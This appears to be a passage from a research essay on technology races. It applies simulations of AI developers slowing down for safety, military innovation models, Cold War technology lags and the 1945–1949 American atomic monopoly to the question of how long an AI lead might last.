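Gan simulated how a leader's slowing down for safety changes the chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. His baseline was a single developer at full speed, with an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project had offered both numbers "for the sake of example", so only the comparisons between policies mean much.

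In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when the leader and a follower race. If the leader pauses for twelve months and moves its capability research into safety, the chance falls to 29%. If it pauses for as long but uses the computing power to serve customers, the chance is 71% and it loses the lead. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the safety research, which makes every later AI model less dangerous.

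Researchers disagree about when the leader should slow down. The AI Futures Project prefers slowing down late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. It criticises fixed limits on research computing because most of the time they gain comes while AI is still fairly weak. In Gan's simulations, slowing down late is worse when a follower is racing. A cap on monthly risk, which slows the leader mostly at the end, lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%. But it raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up with very capable and less safe systems. Fixed shares of 5% for capability research and 25% for safety spread the delay out and result in a risk of 41%. The disagreement is partly about the follower, since the argument for slowing down late would be stronger if the follower were far behind or had slowed down too.

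All these figures assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other side. If the follower's project instead runs to completion, the twelve-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. Gan suggests that the winner might end the danger through "a defensive intervention". A state that could impose this on an unwilling rival would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage. A pause by the leader alone therefore brings a large safety benefit only if the leader gains such power when it finishes, or if the follower accepts its help.

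### Keeping a weapon in reserve

A state can also continue research without fielding the results. Blanken and Lepore (2011), in *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology*, modelled states competing over military technology. Each state can field any level of technology up to the best it can make. It can introduce something new, imitate its rivals or withdraw from the contest. They concluded that a state with a large lead should sometimes withhold a new weapon and release it only to surpass what a rival has built.

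Fielding a better weapon makes the leader stronger if war comes soon, but it also gives rivals something to copy. Once they have copied it, the leader may be worse off than before, particularly if the new weapon makes the leader's existing forces obsolete.

As a simplified example, suppose a new weapon raises the leader's chance of winning a war by 15 percentage points until rivals copy it. Afterwards, the leader's chance is 20 points lower than if nobody had the weapon. The leader should withhold the weapon if the 15-point gain, multiplied by the chance of war now, is smaller than the 20-point loss, multiplied by the chance of war later and by a discount factor. The discount factor is how much the leader cares about the later period compared with the present.

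| Chance of war now | Chance of war later | D | Gain from fielding now | Discounted loss later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9 | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | Withhold |
| 20% | 10% | 0.9 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points | Field |
| 10% | 10% | 0.7 | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | Field |

A leader withholds the weapon only if it is patient and does not expect war soon. The calculation also assumes that rivals would not develop the weapon on their own. If they are about to, withholding gives up the early gain without preventing the later loss, so the argument applies to a leader with a large lead.

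Blanken and Lepore based their model on what Admiral Jackie Fisher, who ran the British navy before the First World War, called "plunging". Fisher wanted to wait until a rival had committed its money and shipyards to a design, then quickly build a much better ship. This requires the leader to know more than its rivals and also to build faster.

Their historical test is the British navy. A submarine, mine or torpedo was a cheap way to threaten a large surface fleet, and Britain had the largest. According to *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (Rodriguez, Blanken and Lepore, 2017), Britain understood these weapons well and discouraged them for decades. In a 1901 internal memorandum, Sir Arthur Wilson, the admiral responsible for the navy's ships and equipment, recalled that the navy had proved by experiment that a promising submarine design from about 1879 was practicable, then given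 the inventor no further encouragement. Wilson claimed that this approach had delayed submarines by about 20 years and mines by half a century.

Germany then began a large naval programme with laws passed in 1898 and 1900. In 1901 H. O. Arnold-Forster, a senior Admiralty official, agreed that discouragement had been the right policy but wrote that it was no longer possible, and recommended "unostentatious progress" instead. By 1914 Britain had more submarines than Germany. This sequence fits the model, since Britain held back while it had no close rival and built submarines once it had one.

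It is weaker evidence that withholding worked. Wilson was praising his own side's policy, and inventors in other countries were developing submarines whether or not the British navy encouraged them. France had several before Britain had any. When Britain started building naval submarines in 1901, it licensed an American design, which suggests it had not been keeping a superior technology in reserve.

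The battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906 is harder still to fit into the theory. Its designers gave up some heavy armour for speed, and *Lessons of the Dreadnought* (2006) describes a ship that could outrun any vessel it met and fire 850-pound shells from beyond the enemy's range. Building it could be called a plunge, since it surpassed every battleship afloat, but many of those were British, so Britain also devalued its own lead. Germany soon built ships of the same type. The United States and Japan were also working on battleships armed mainly with heavy guns, so if Britain had waited, another country might have built one first.

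Historians disagree about Fisher's aims too. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert argue that he preferred fast battlecruisers and submarines to battleships, partly because money was short. Later historians, including Matthew Seligmann and Christopher Bell, dispute much of this account. If the budget drove Fisher's choices, the *Dreadnought* is weak evidence about whether a leader can time its innovations to defeat a rival's plans.

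Rodriguez, Blanken and Lepore think the United States made the opposite mistake in the 1990s. It developed the F-22 and F-35 fighters when nobody could challenge it in the air, and China then built the J-31, probably with technology stolen from them. Their advice has a limit here, because keeping finished aircraft out of service does not stop spies from stealing the designs from the developer. The three also point out that the Victorian navy could largely control its own shipyards, while start-ups outside government control now do much of the leading work in technologies such as AI.

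For an AI company, the equivalent of a weapon in reserve is a model that it uses internally and does not sell. Withholding the model would deny followers a model to distil, but the company would lose revenue. The company would gain time for safety work only if it also slowed its research, because otherwise it would keep training more capable systems privately. In Gan's terms, withholding a model lowers δ but does not change v.

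### What each side knows about the other

A leader and its follower may both be unsure how far apart they are. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a research capability that is fixed during the race, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. The winner then uses the technology, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals the level of safety it chose.

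Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 minus its *enmity*. At an enmity of 1, a safe win by the rival is as bad as a disaster. *Decisiveness* is how reliably better performance wins the race. When it is low, the weaker state often wins by luck.

In the simplest case, the better performer always wins and both sides know each other's capability. The leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader turns its spare capability into safety up to the point where the follower would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

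| Leader's lead in capability | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |

A leader can justify full safety only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the competitors, so a small lead is enough between friendly states. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States would not have taken the same risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

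Knowing the rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but cut corners to win if they discover they are close. If each knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states that take risks because they expect to be behind. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above it. At 6, a state that performs better by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, so luck still plays a large part at the point where public knowledge becomes more dangerous.

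Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, a belief Nikita Khrushchev encouraged with public boasts. The United States built missiles rapidly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In the opposite case, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, pushed the American satellite programme forward. One launch failed in December and another succeeded in January.

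These cases show that beliefs about a rival affect speed. They are weaker evidence about safety, since a country can build more missiles without building more dangerous ones. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it across all the races that could have been included.

In the basic model, a wide, known lead always lowers the risk, but it may not in a longer race. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a dynamic model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a larger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A bitter rival that expects to lose may deploy an unsafe version early because it has no other way to win. A leader might then reduce the danger by slowing down to let such a rival draw closer, though Gan's simulations suggest the opposite.

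Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked at races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster, for example because both states run risky tests along the way. Both then spend less on safety. A careful state bears the whole loss in performance, but its care removes only part of the danger, and its rival gets some of the benefit. This version is closer to AI, where several developers run powerful systems long before anyone has won.

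The model's states can neither copy each other nor stop and restart. The model therefore describes the temptation to cut corners near the end of a race better than it describes a leader who is a year ahead.

### When a leader must press on

Stopping is too dangerous for a leader if the follower would catch up before the pause ends and could do lasting damage while ahead. Briefly losing first place does little harm if the leader can restart and regain it, as in Gan's 36-month simulation. But if the follower could use a few months ahead to disable the leader's weapons or data centres, even a small chance of being overtaken would be too high.

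Slowing down is less demanding, because the leader only has to stay ahead of the follower's own research. If the follower depends mainly on copying, the leader can slow down a great deal, and withholding a technology also works best against this kind of follower. But a leader whose follower has nearly as much computing power and talent can hardly slow down at all. It has to keep going or persuade the follower to slow down too.

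A leader that expects a war soon, or sees a rival about to field the same weapon, gains nothing by keeping its own finished weapon in reserve. Arnold-Forster reached this conclusion about submarines in 1901. This is a reason to deploy existing systems, but it doesn't mean the leader must also run its research at full speed.

In a close race between bitter rivals where slightly better performance wins, a leader that unilaterally becomes more careful may lose to someone less careful. The argument for pressing on is strongest in this kind of race, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger of disaster is also greatest there. The argument applies only if the race really is that decisive, and a leader that wrongly believes it is will take those risks needlessly.

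A leader will rarely know how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, but it could learn something about this by slowing down. In the example with a six-month lag, suppose the leader halves its speed. After five months, a follower that gets 80% of its progress by copying will have slowed by about a quarter, while one that copies nothing will not have slowed at all. The leader loses some of its lead in both cases, and it could tell them apart only if it could measure the follower's progress to within a few months.

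## How long technological leads have lasted

Past technology races are one source of figures for a model of catch-up times, but those figures are mostly calendar lags. Because the leaders in these races kept working, the lags don't directly measure catch-up times.

### Races between states

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both regarded as strategically important. He estimated that the second country trailed the first by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. The table below gives the dates behind those estimates and adds early-warning radar and stealth aircraft. "Second" means the next country to pass the test named in the first column.

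| Technology and test | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first explosion | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, first explosion of a two-stage device | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month |
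| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 months |
| Multiple-warhead missile in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 60 months |
| Radar directing a national air defence | Britain, by 1940 | Germany, after the Battle of Britain | about 9 months |
| Stealth combat aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | about 34 years |

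Several of these lags depend heavily on what counts as achieving the technology. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, when the Soviet Union exploded a device that got most of its energy from fission. Counting that device would cut the lag from 36 months to nine. Alan Shepard, the first American in space, made only a suborbital flight. The United States first put a person into orbit in February 1962, ten months after the Soviet Union.

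For intercontinental missiles, even which country led depends on the measure. The Soviet R-7 flew its full range in August 1957, about 15 months before the American Atlas did, but the Atlas entered service first. For multiple-warhead missiles, the United States led by five years, whether measured by first test or by entry into service. It first tested one in August 1968, and the Soviet Union did so in August 1973.

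A short lag doesn't show that a follower can copy quickly. The Americans were already building satellites when Sputnik flew, and would probably have launched one soon even if it hadn't. In the cases where the lag was one to four months, both countries had been working towards the same goal for years.

The gap to the third country was often much longer. France launched its first satellite in 1965, eight years after Sputnik. The United States sent a person into space within weeks of the Soviet Union, but China didn't do so until 2003, 42 years later.

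Leads lasted far longer when people and information travelled slowly. Bostrom notes that China may have produced silk from around 3000 BC, and that the technique reached Japan only around AD 300 and Byzantium in 522. Europeans learned to make porcelain in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese.

His closest comparison to AI is a mathematical discovery, because it needed no factories. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found a method of encryption that lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academics in the United States discovered the same method independently and published it in 1978. GCHQ's lead lasted only about five years even though it had kept the method secret, and it found little use for the method in that time.

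Bostrom concluded that leads of a few months to a few years are typical of strategic technologies. He compared them with how long AI might take to go from human level to far beyond it. If that transition takes hours or days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time. If it takes months or years, the historical leads are compatible with either outcome.

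### Radar and stealth aircraft

The US Air Force officer Mark Brow studied how long a military advantage lasts and what limits it. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft. For each he examined four variables:

- the political context, including how many great powers there were
- the scientific and industrial base
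- security, meaning how well a country kept its secrets
- systemic integration, meaning how well the armed forces combined the technology with other equipment, procedures and strategy

He found that Britain's advantage in radar lasted about nine months in 1940, America's advantage in atomic weapons ended with the first Soviet test in 1949, and its advantage in stealth lasted from the mid-1980s to 2002.

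Britain led in radar despite having inferior equipment. By 1938 Germany had the Freya radar, which used shorter wavelengths and was more accurate than the British Chain Home stations. Germany also had more industry to draw on. Brow measured this with an index that averages a country's share of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. In 1940 Germany scored 0.171 and Britain 0.094.

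But the British had spent years preparing for one danger, a repeat of the German air raids of the First World War. Under the system named after Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, radar stations reported to a central command that sent fighters to meet each raid, so pilots didn't have to patrol around the clock. The Germans planned for quick offensives and saw less need for defensive radar. They divided their radar work among early warning, navigation and other uses, and each unit relied on its own radar sets.

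Germany also failed to recognise Britain's radar network, Chain Home, which transmitted at a wavelength of about 12 metres. The Germans detected the signals, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that anyone would use such long waves for radar. In July 1940 a Luftwaffe intelligence survey of British air strength left out the network.

Once the Allies began bombing Germany, the Germans quickly organised their own radar into an effective warning system, because they already had the equipment. The nine-month figure is rough. Brow ties it to the Battle of Britain, which British historians usually date from July to October 1940, and the Chain Home radars had been operating since before the war.

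Stealth was a harder technical problem. The distance at which radar detects an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar reflection. Halving the reflection shortens the distance by only 16%, while reducing it a thousandfold shortens the distance by 82%. In the early 1970s most designers believed reductions on that scale were impossible, so they made little effort to achieve them.

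Starting in 1974, engineers at the American company Lockheed used a computer program to calculate radar reflections and found that flat, angled panels could reduce them. A paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, which US intelligence had translated in 1971, played a central part in Lockheed's bid for a contract. The Soviet Union had the theory first and scored higher than the United States on Brow's index throughout the 1980s, but it kept investing in air defences instead of stealth aircraft.

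After Lockheed won the prototype contract in 1976, the government kept the project's existence secret. Alan Brown, one of the designers, said secrecy also served to "deny an adversary the knowledge that a problem has been solved". The United States revealed the F-117 stealth fighter in 1988. On the first day of the 1991 war against Iraq, F-117s made up 2.5% of the force and attacked 31% of the targets.

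The American lead in stealth lasted longer than Britain's lead in radar partly because a follower had to design and pay for a new kind of aircraft, while Germany only had to reorganise equipment it owned. Britain was also at war with a strong industrial power, whereas the Soviet Union, the opponent the Americans had designed stealth for, collapsed in 1991. The countries they then used it against could not build modern aircraft of any kind. So the stealth lead lasted twenty years partly because the competitor had disappeared.

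Brow ranks integration and an unstable political context as the most important variables. These may help explain how a country gains an advantage, but they cannot explain how long the advantage lasts, since he finds both in the radar and stealth cases. The evidence better supports his observation that duration depends on whether an adversary can match the technology. His index measures that ability poorly because it counts steel and population but leaves out electronics and computing.

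The end date of 2002 is also debatable. That year, a Washington think tank published its first public papers on "anti-access" strategies, which use missiles, sensors and layered defences to keep American forces at a distance. Serbia had already shot down an F-117 in 1999, and no other country had a stealth aircraft in service until 2017. According to Brow, China and Russia ended the advantage by countering it before they could copy it. A table of first and second holders does not show leads lost in this way.

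### Cost, organisation and complexity

Brow took part of his framework from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who set out his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz argues that two factors determine which countries adopt a military innovation and how fast it spreads. *Financial intensity* is how much money and industry a country needs to adopt the innovation. *Organisational capital* is the ability of armed forces to change how they work. Horowitz expects it to be lower in old organisations with fixed ideas of their task.

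Countries usually start to respond to an innovation after what Horowitz calls a *demonstration point*, when its value becomes clear to everyone. For stealth, this was the 1991 Gulf War. Countries that cannot afford to adopt the innovation, or cannot reorganise to use it, may instead look for a way to counter it or for an ally.

Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, so the main barriers are money and technical capacity. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganisation. A navy must learn to run an airfield at sea and to fight in a new way, and few navies have managed it. A rich, established power can fall behind when an innovation is cheap but requires new habits. Radar was such an innovation. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship, and Germany could easily have afforded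 the same.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that latecomers no longer gain an advantage by copying them, so leads in weapons may now last longer. Many scholars have assumed that latecomers have this advantage because copying is cheaper than inventing. Gilli and Gilli accept that this was often true of weapons in the late nineteenth century.

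A modern fighter has a vast number of parts and a lot of software, and changing one part can cause trouble in many others. Engineers learn to solve these problems through years of trial and error, and much of what they learn is never written down. A spy who steals the drawings therefore gets only some of the knowledge needed to build the aircraft. Gilli and Gilli contrast Germany, which soon built a battleship to rival the *Dreadnought*, with China, which struggled to match American stealth fighters despite heavy investment and extensive espionage.

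Two cases can't establish a general trend, and China has made progress since. The fairest comparison is between its J-20 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2017, and the American F-22, which entered service about 12 years earlier. Early J-20s used Russian engines, but China has since switched to its own. By most estimates, it now has more J-20s than the 187 F-22s the United States built for service. Outsiders still can't say how well the two aircraft compare in combat.

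The argument from complexity applies more strongly to advanced AI chips than to trained models, which a thief can copy whole. Training a better successor is more like building a fighter jet, because it draws on experience that the stolen files do not contain.

### Commercial competitors

Companies have been losing their monopolies on new products faster. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986* (2001), Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort examined 46 major new products and found that the average time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attributed much of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies.

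This trend is the opposite of the one Gilli and Gilli describe. The two differ partly because companies can buy a rival's product, hire its engineers and order parts from the same suppliers, all of which are much harder with a foreign fighter aircraft. AI developers are like these companies as long as they sell access to their models and their staff can change jobs. If a government took over the leading project and closed it off, the project would be more like the stealth programme.

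Agarwal and Gort measured when competitors entered a market, which happens before they catch up. A new entrant may sell an inferior product to a few customers for years. The figures therefore show how long a company could expect to be alone in a market, but its lead in quality or sales could last much longer.

Christiano, who expected commercial pressure to make a leader share its inventions, also estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world (KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book). By the same arithmetic, a company spending 100 billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase.

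### From early parity to lasting dominance

In a few technologies, countries started out roughly level, then one pulled ahead and stayed ahead for decades. Aircraft carriers are the clearest case. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and the United States and Japan each had a carrier by the end of 1922. In December 1941 Japan had ten carriers and the United States had seven. By the end of the war the US Navy had about 100, most of them small escort carriers, and had destroyed Japan's carrier force. No other navy has come close to matching the American carrier fleet since.

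Cars followed a similar course in peacetime. France built about half of the world's cars in 1903. American companies then took the lead and developed mass production, and by 1929 the United States was building more than 80% of the world's motor vehicles. It was the largest producer for most of the next half-century, until Japan overtook it in 1980.

In both cases the other countries knew how to make the product. The United States pulled ahead because it could make far more of it, thanks to a large home market, abundant resources and factories that no enemy bombed. War also damaged or destroyed several of its competitors. Stealth fits this pattern only partly. The United States and the Soviet Union had comparable scientific ability, but the United States backed the idea, kept it secret and outlasted the Soviet Union.

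By contrast, the United States did not gain lasting dominance in missiles, even when the Soviet Union was five years late with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union answered each American advance because it had the industry to do so and considered the matter vital to its survival.

None of these long leads gave the United States anything like world domination, and its carriers did not bring victory in Korea or Vietnam.

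Readers in KatjaGrace's group offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of technology bringing domination. In each case, a few hundred Spaniards with steel, guns and horses defeated an empire of millions. Other readers replied that disease killed much of the population, that the Spaniards took rulers hostage and that large numbers of local people fought on their side. These societies had also developed without contact with Europe, so technology had no chance to spread between them and the two sides did not start at parity. The conquests show what a very large gap might do, but they give little reason to expect one between competitors who watch and copy each other.

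### Weaknesses in the record

The table contains only eight technologies, and they are not independent. Six describe the same two superpowers over 30 years. In three of those six, the Soviet entry depended on versions of a single rocket, the R-7, which served as a missile and launched the first satellite and the first person into space. If the R-7 had failed, all three lags would have been different. An average of the eight lags would suggest more precision than the data can support.

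Famous races are also a biased sample. People remember a technology as a race when at least two countries tried hard to win, which tends to select for short lags. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so since. Including that case would add a lead of 57 years so far. It wouldn't show that the feat was impossible to copy, because the Soviet Union abandoned its attempt in the 1970s and for decades afterwards no government thought a landing was worth the cost. Secrecy could also bias the sample, since historians can't count leads that nobody has disclosed.

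Comparing first dates also leaves out how much of a technology each side had. The Soviet Union put its first intercontinental missiles into service only four months after the United States, but it did not have more of them than the United States until around 1970. In 1960, eleven years after the first Soviet atomic test, the United States had 3,127 strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had 354, according to figures that Brow cites.

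The lag was four months or ten years, depending on what the weapons were for. A country that wants to deter an attack may need only a few weapons that are sure to survive, so the first date matters most. A country that wants to disarm its opponent needs large numbers and the ability to use them together. The same distinction applies to AI, where the hardware gap Sytsma describes can persist after a follower has matched the leader's best model.

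## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

For 49 months the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It tested the first on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The United States also had 38% of the world total on Brow's index of national strength at the end of the war, while the Soviet Union had 12% in 1946. Yet communist governments loyal to Moscow took control of most of eastern Europe in these years, and the United States prevented neither that nor the Soviet bomb. This suggests that sole possession of a transformative weapon does not guarantee a decisive strategic advantage.

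### Too few bombs

The American stockpile was tiny until 1948. The lower count below comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the higher one from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.

| Year | Bombs, lower count | Bombs, higher count | Total explosive power, lower count |
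|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 40 kilotons |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 kilotons |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 kilotons |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 kilotons |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 kilotons |

The counts may differ partly because the United States stored its bombs as separate parts. In April 1947 it probably had complete sets of parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled.

The United States produced atomic bombs more slowly than officials had expected. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that estimates made shortly after the war put output at 10 to 12 plutonium bombs a year. But the Department of Energy counts only seven new bombs in 1946 and four in 1947. Many scientists had gone back to their universities, and the operators had shut down one of the three plutonium reactors to preserve it.

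In September 1945, air force planners asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb programme (the Manhattan Project), called the request excessive in his reply, *Atomic Bomb Production* (Groves, 1945). The United States did not have 123 bombs until 1949, the last year of the monopoly.

Delivering the bombs was another problem. Until 1948 the air force had only about 30 aircraft that could carry one, all based in New Mexico, and a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble each bomb. The aircraft could not reach most Soviet cities from the United States and return, so they depended on bases abroad. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, he ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, 150 crews flew the mission, but none completed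 it as directed and few found the city. LeMay's war plan of March 1949 called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more bombs than the United States had in 1948 by either count.

### What an atomic attack could have achieved

In May 1949 six officers from the air force, army and navy estimated the effects of an attack on 70 Soviet cities that went exactly to plan. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) concluded that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, though the Soviet Union could eventually repair the damage. It also concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender, and that it would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government said about the West and make them more willing to fight.

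American atomic bombing would not have stopped the Soviet army from advancing quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would have weakened it later. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, and its allies were exhausted. The Soviet Union could therefore threaten to invade Western Europe if the United States attacked.

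These estimates assumed that every bomb reached its target, which is hard to believe given the Dayton exercise. Harmon and colleagues still recommended using the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, accepted most of the findings but treated the psychological ones as informed opinion. According to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*, a later study, which the president heard about in January 1950, found deficiencies that would have prevented the air force from carrying out its newer war plan.

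Secrecy made planning harder. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs or 500. Even the intelligence committee that forecast the course of a Soviet offensive did not know when American atomic attacks would come or how large they would be.

The monopoly still had some value. Brow argues that it let the United States send soldiers home while balancing the larger Soviet army, and gave American leaders the confidence to stay in Europe. Its value for coercion is harder to show. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade ten months later. The success of the Western airlift is enough to explain why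 he did, but fear of the bomb may have helped deter him from shooting down the transport planes.

### Preventive war and ultimatums

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately proposed threatening to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union left Berlin and eastern Germany.

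The American government rejected such ideas. *NSC 68*, a policy paper written for Truman in April 1950, a few months after the monopoly ended, gives the main reasons. An atomic attack would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would also find an unprovoked attack repugnant.

An ultimatum had the same weakness, because it threatened the same war. If Stalin had refused, the United States would have had to either start a war it was not sure of winning or back down, which would have made its later threats less believable.

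Truman was reluctant to use atomic bombs again. After the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that no more be used without his express permission and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948, during the Berlin crisis, he refused to hand the bombs over to the military. It is hard to say how much his reluctance mattered, because the military case for an attack was also weak. The monopoly years therefore don't show what an American president would have done if victory had been easy and certain.

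### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to end the competition by agreement. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The committee thought inspectors could not reliably police nationally owned plants. If the authority alone could run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would be clear evidence of cheating.

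The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Its main terms were:

- The authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, license the others, and have the right to inspect any country.
- Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to block it.
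- Controls would come in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent.

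One explanation for the failure is that the terms were unfair. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Baruch also demanded that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. This gave Soviet diplomats an easy reason to refuse and added little, since punishing a great power would have meant war with or without a veto.

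Other historians think Stalin would have rejected any plan with serious inspection. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and foreign inspectors would have threatened his secretive police state. Still others doubt that the United States was willing to give up its bombs. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 not to give them up until nobody else could arm, and the United States tested two in the Pacific that month.

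Stalin's early decision to build a bomb is good evidence, though not conclusive, that more generous terms would not have produced an agreement. A government can build a weapon while negotiating to ban it, and in 1947 the Soviet Union did offer limited inspection. But each side's proposal required the other to give up its protection first, and neither trusted the other enough to do so.

In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr had suggested bringing the Soviet Union in as a partner before anyone used the bomb. Churchill refused. Ord thinks the West had little to lose by trying, since Soviet spies were already sending atomic secrets home, but he doesn't know whether the partnership would have prevented the Cold War.

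### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American officials also had little idea how long the monopoly would last. The forecasts in the table come from Brow and from a collection of declassified documents edited by Burr (2009).

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Scientists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory | Possible within a few years, with enough effort |
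| After the war | Groves | At least 20 years away |
| July 1948 | Director of the CIA | Most probably mid-1953, possibly mid-1950 |
| July 1949 | Several agencies jointly | Most probably mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | CIA analysts | Most probably mid-1953 |

The last forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was made three weeks after the first Soviet test. The scientists' forecasts were the most accurate. They reasoned that the bomb had required no new fundamental principles, so another country could repeat the work. Groves based his forecast on Soviet industry, which he thought lacked the precision and skilled people for the job.

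He also relied too much on control of uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, but uranium is common enough in poorer ore that controlling the high-grade ore could not work for long. The CIA had secret reports that a factory in the Soviet zone of Germany was making a metal used in producing uranium, but its forecasters failed to consider them.

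A leader that expects its monopoly to last another four years has less reason to hurry towards an agreement or an attack. If the American monopoly had lasted until mid-1953, as forecast, it would also have tested American restraint much more. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs by the lower count, about seven times as many as in 1949, with 17 times the total explosive power. Some of that growth was a reaction to the Soviet test, so the stockpile would probably have grown more slowly without that test.

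### What shortened the monopoly

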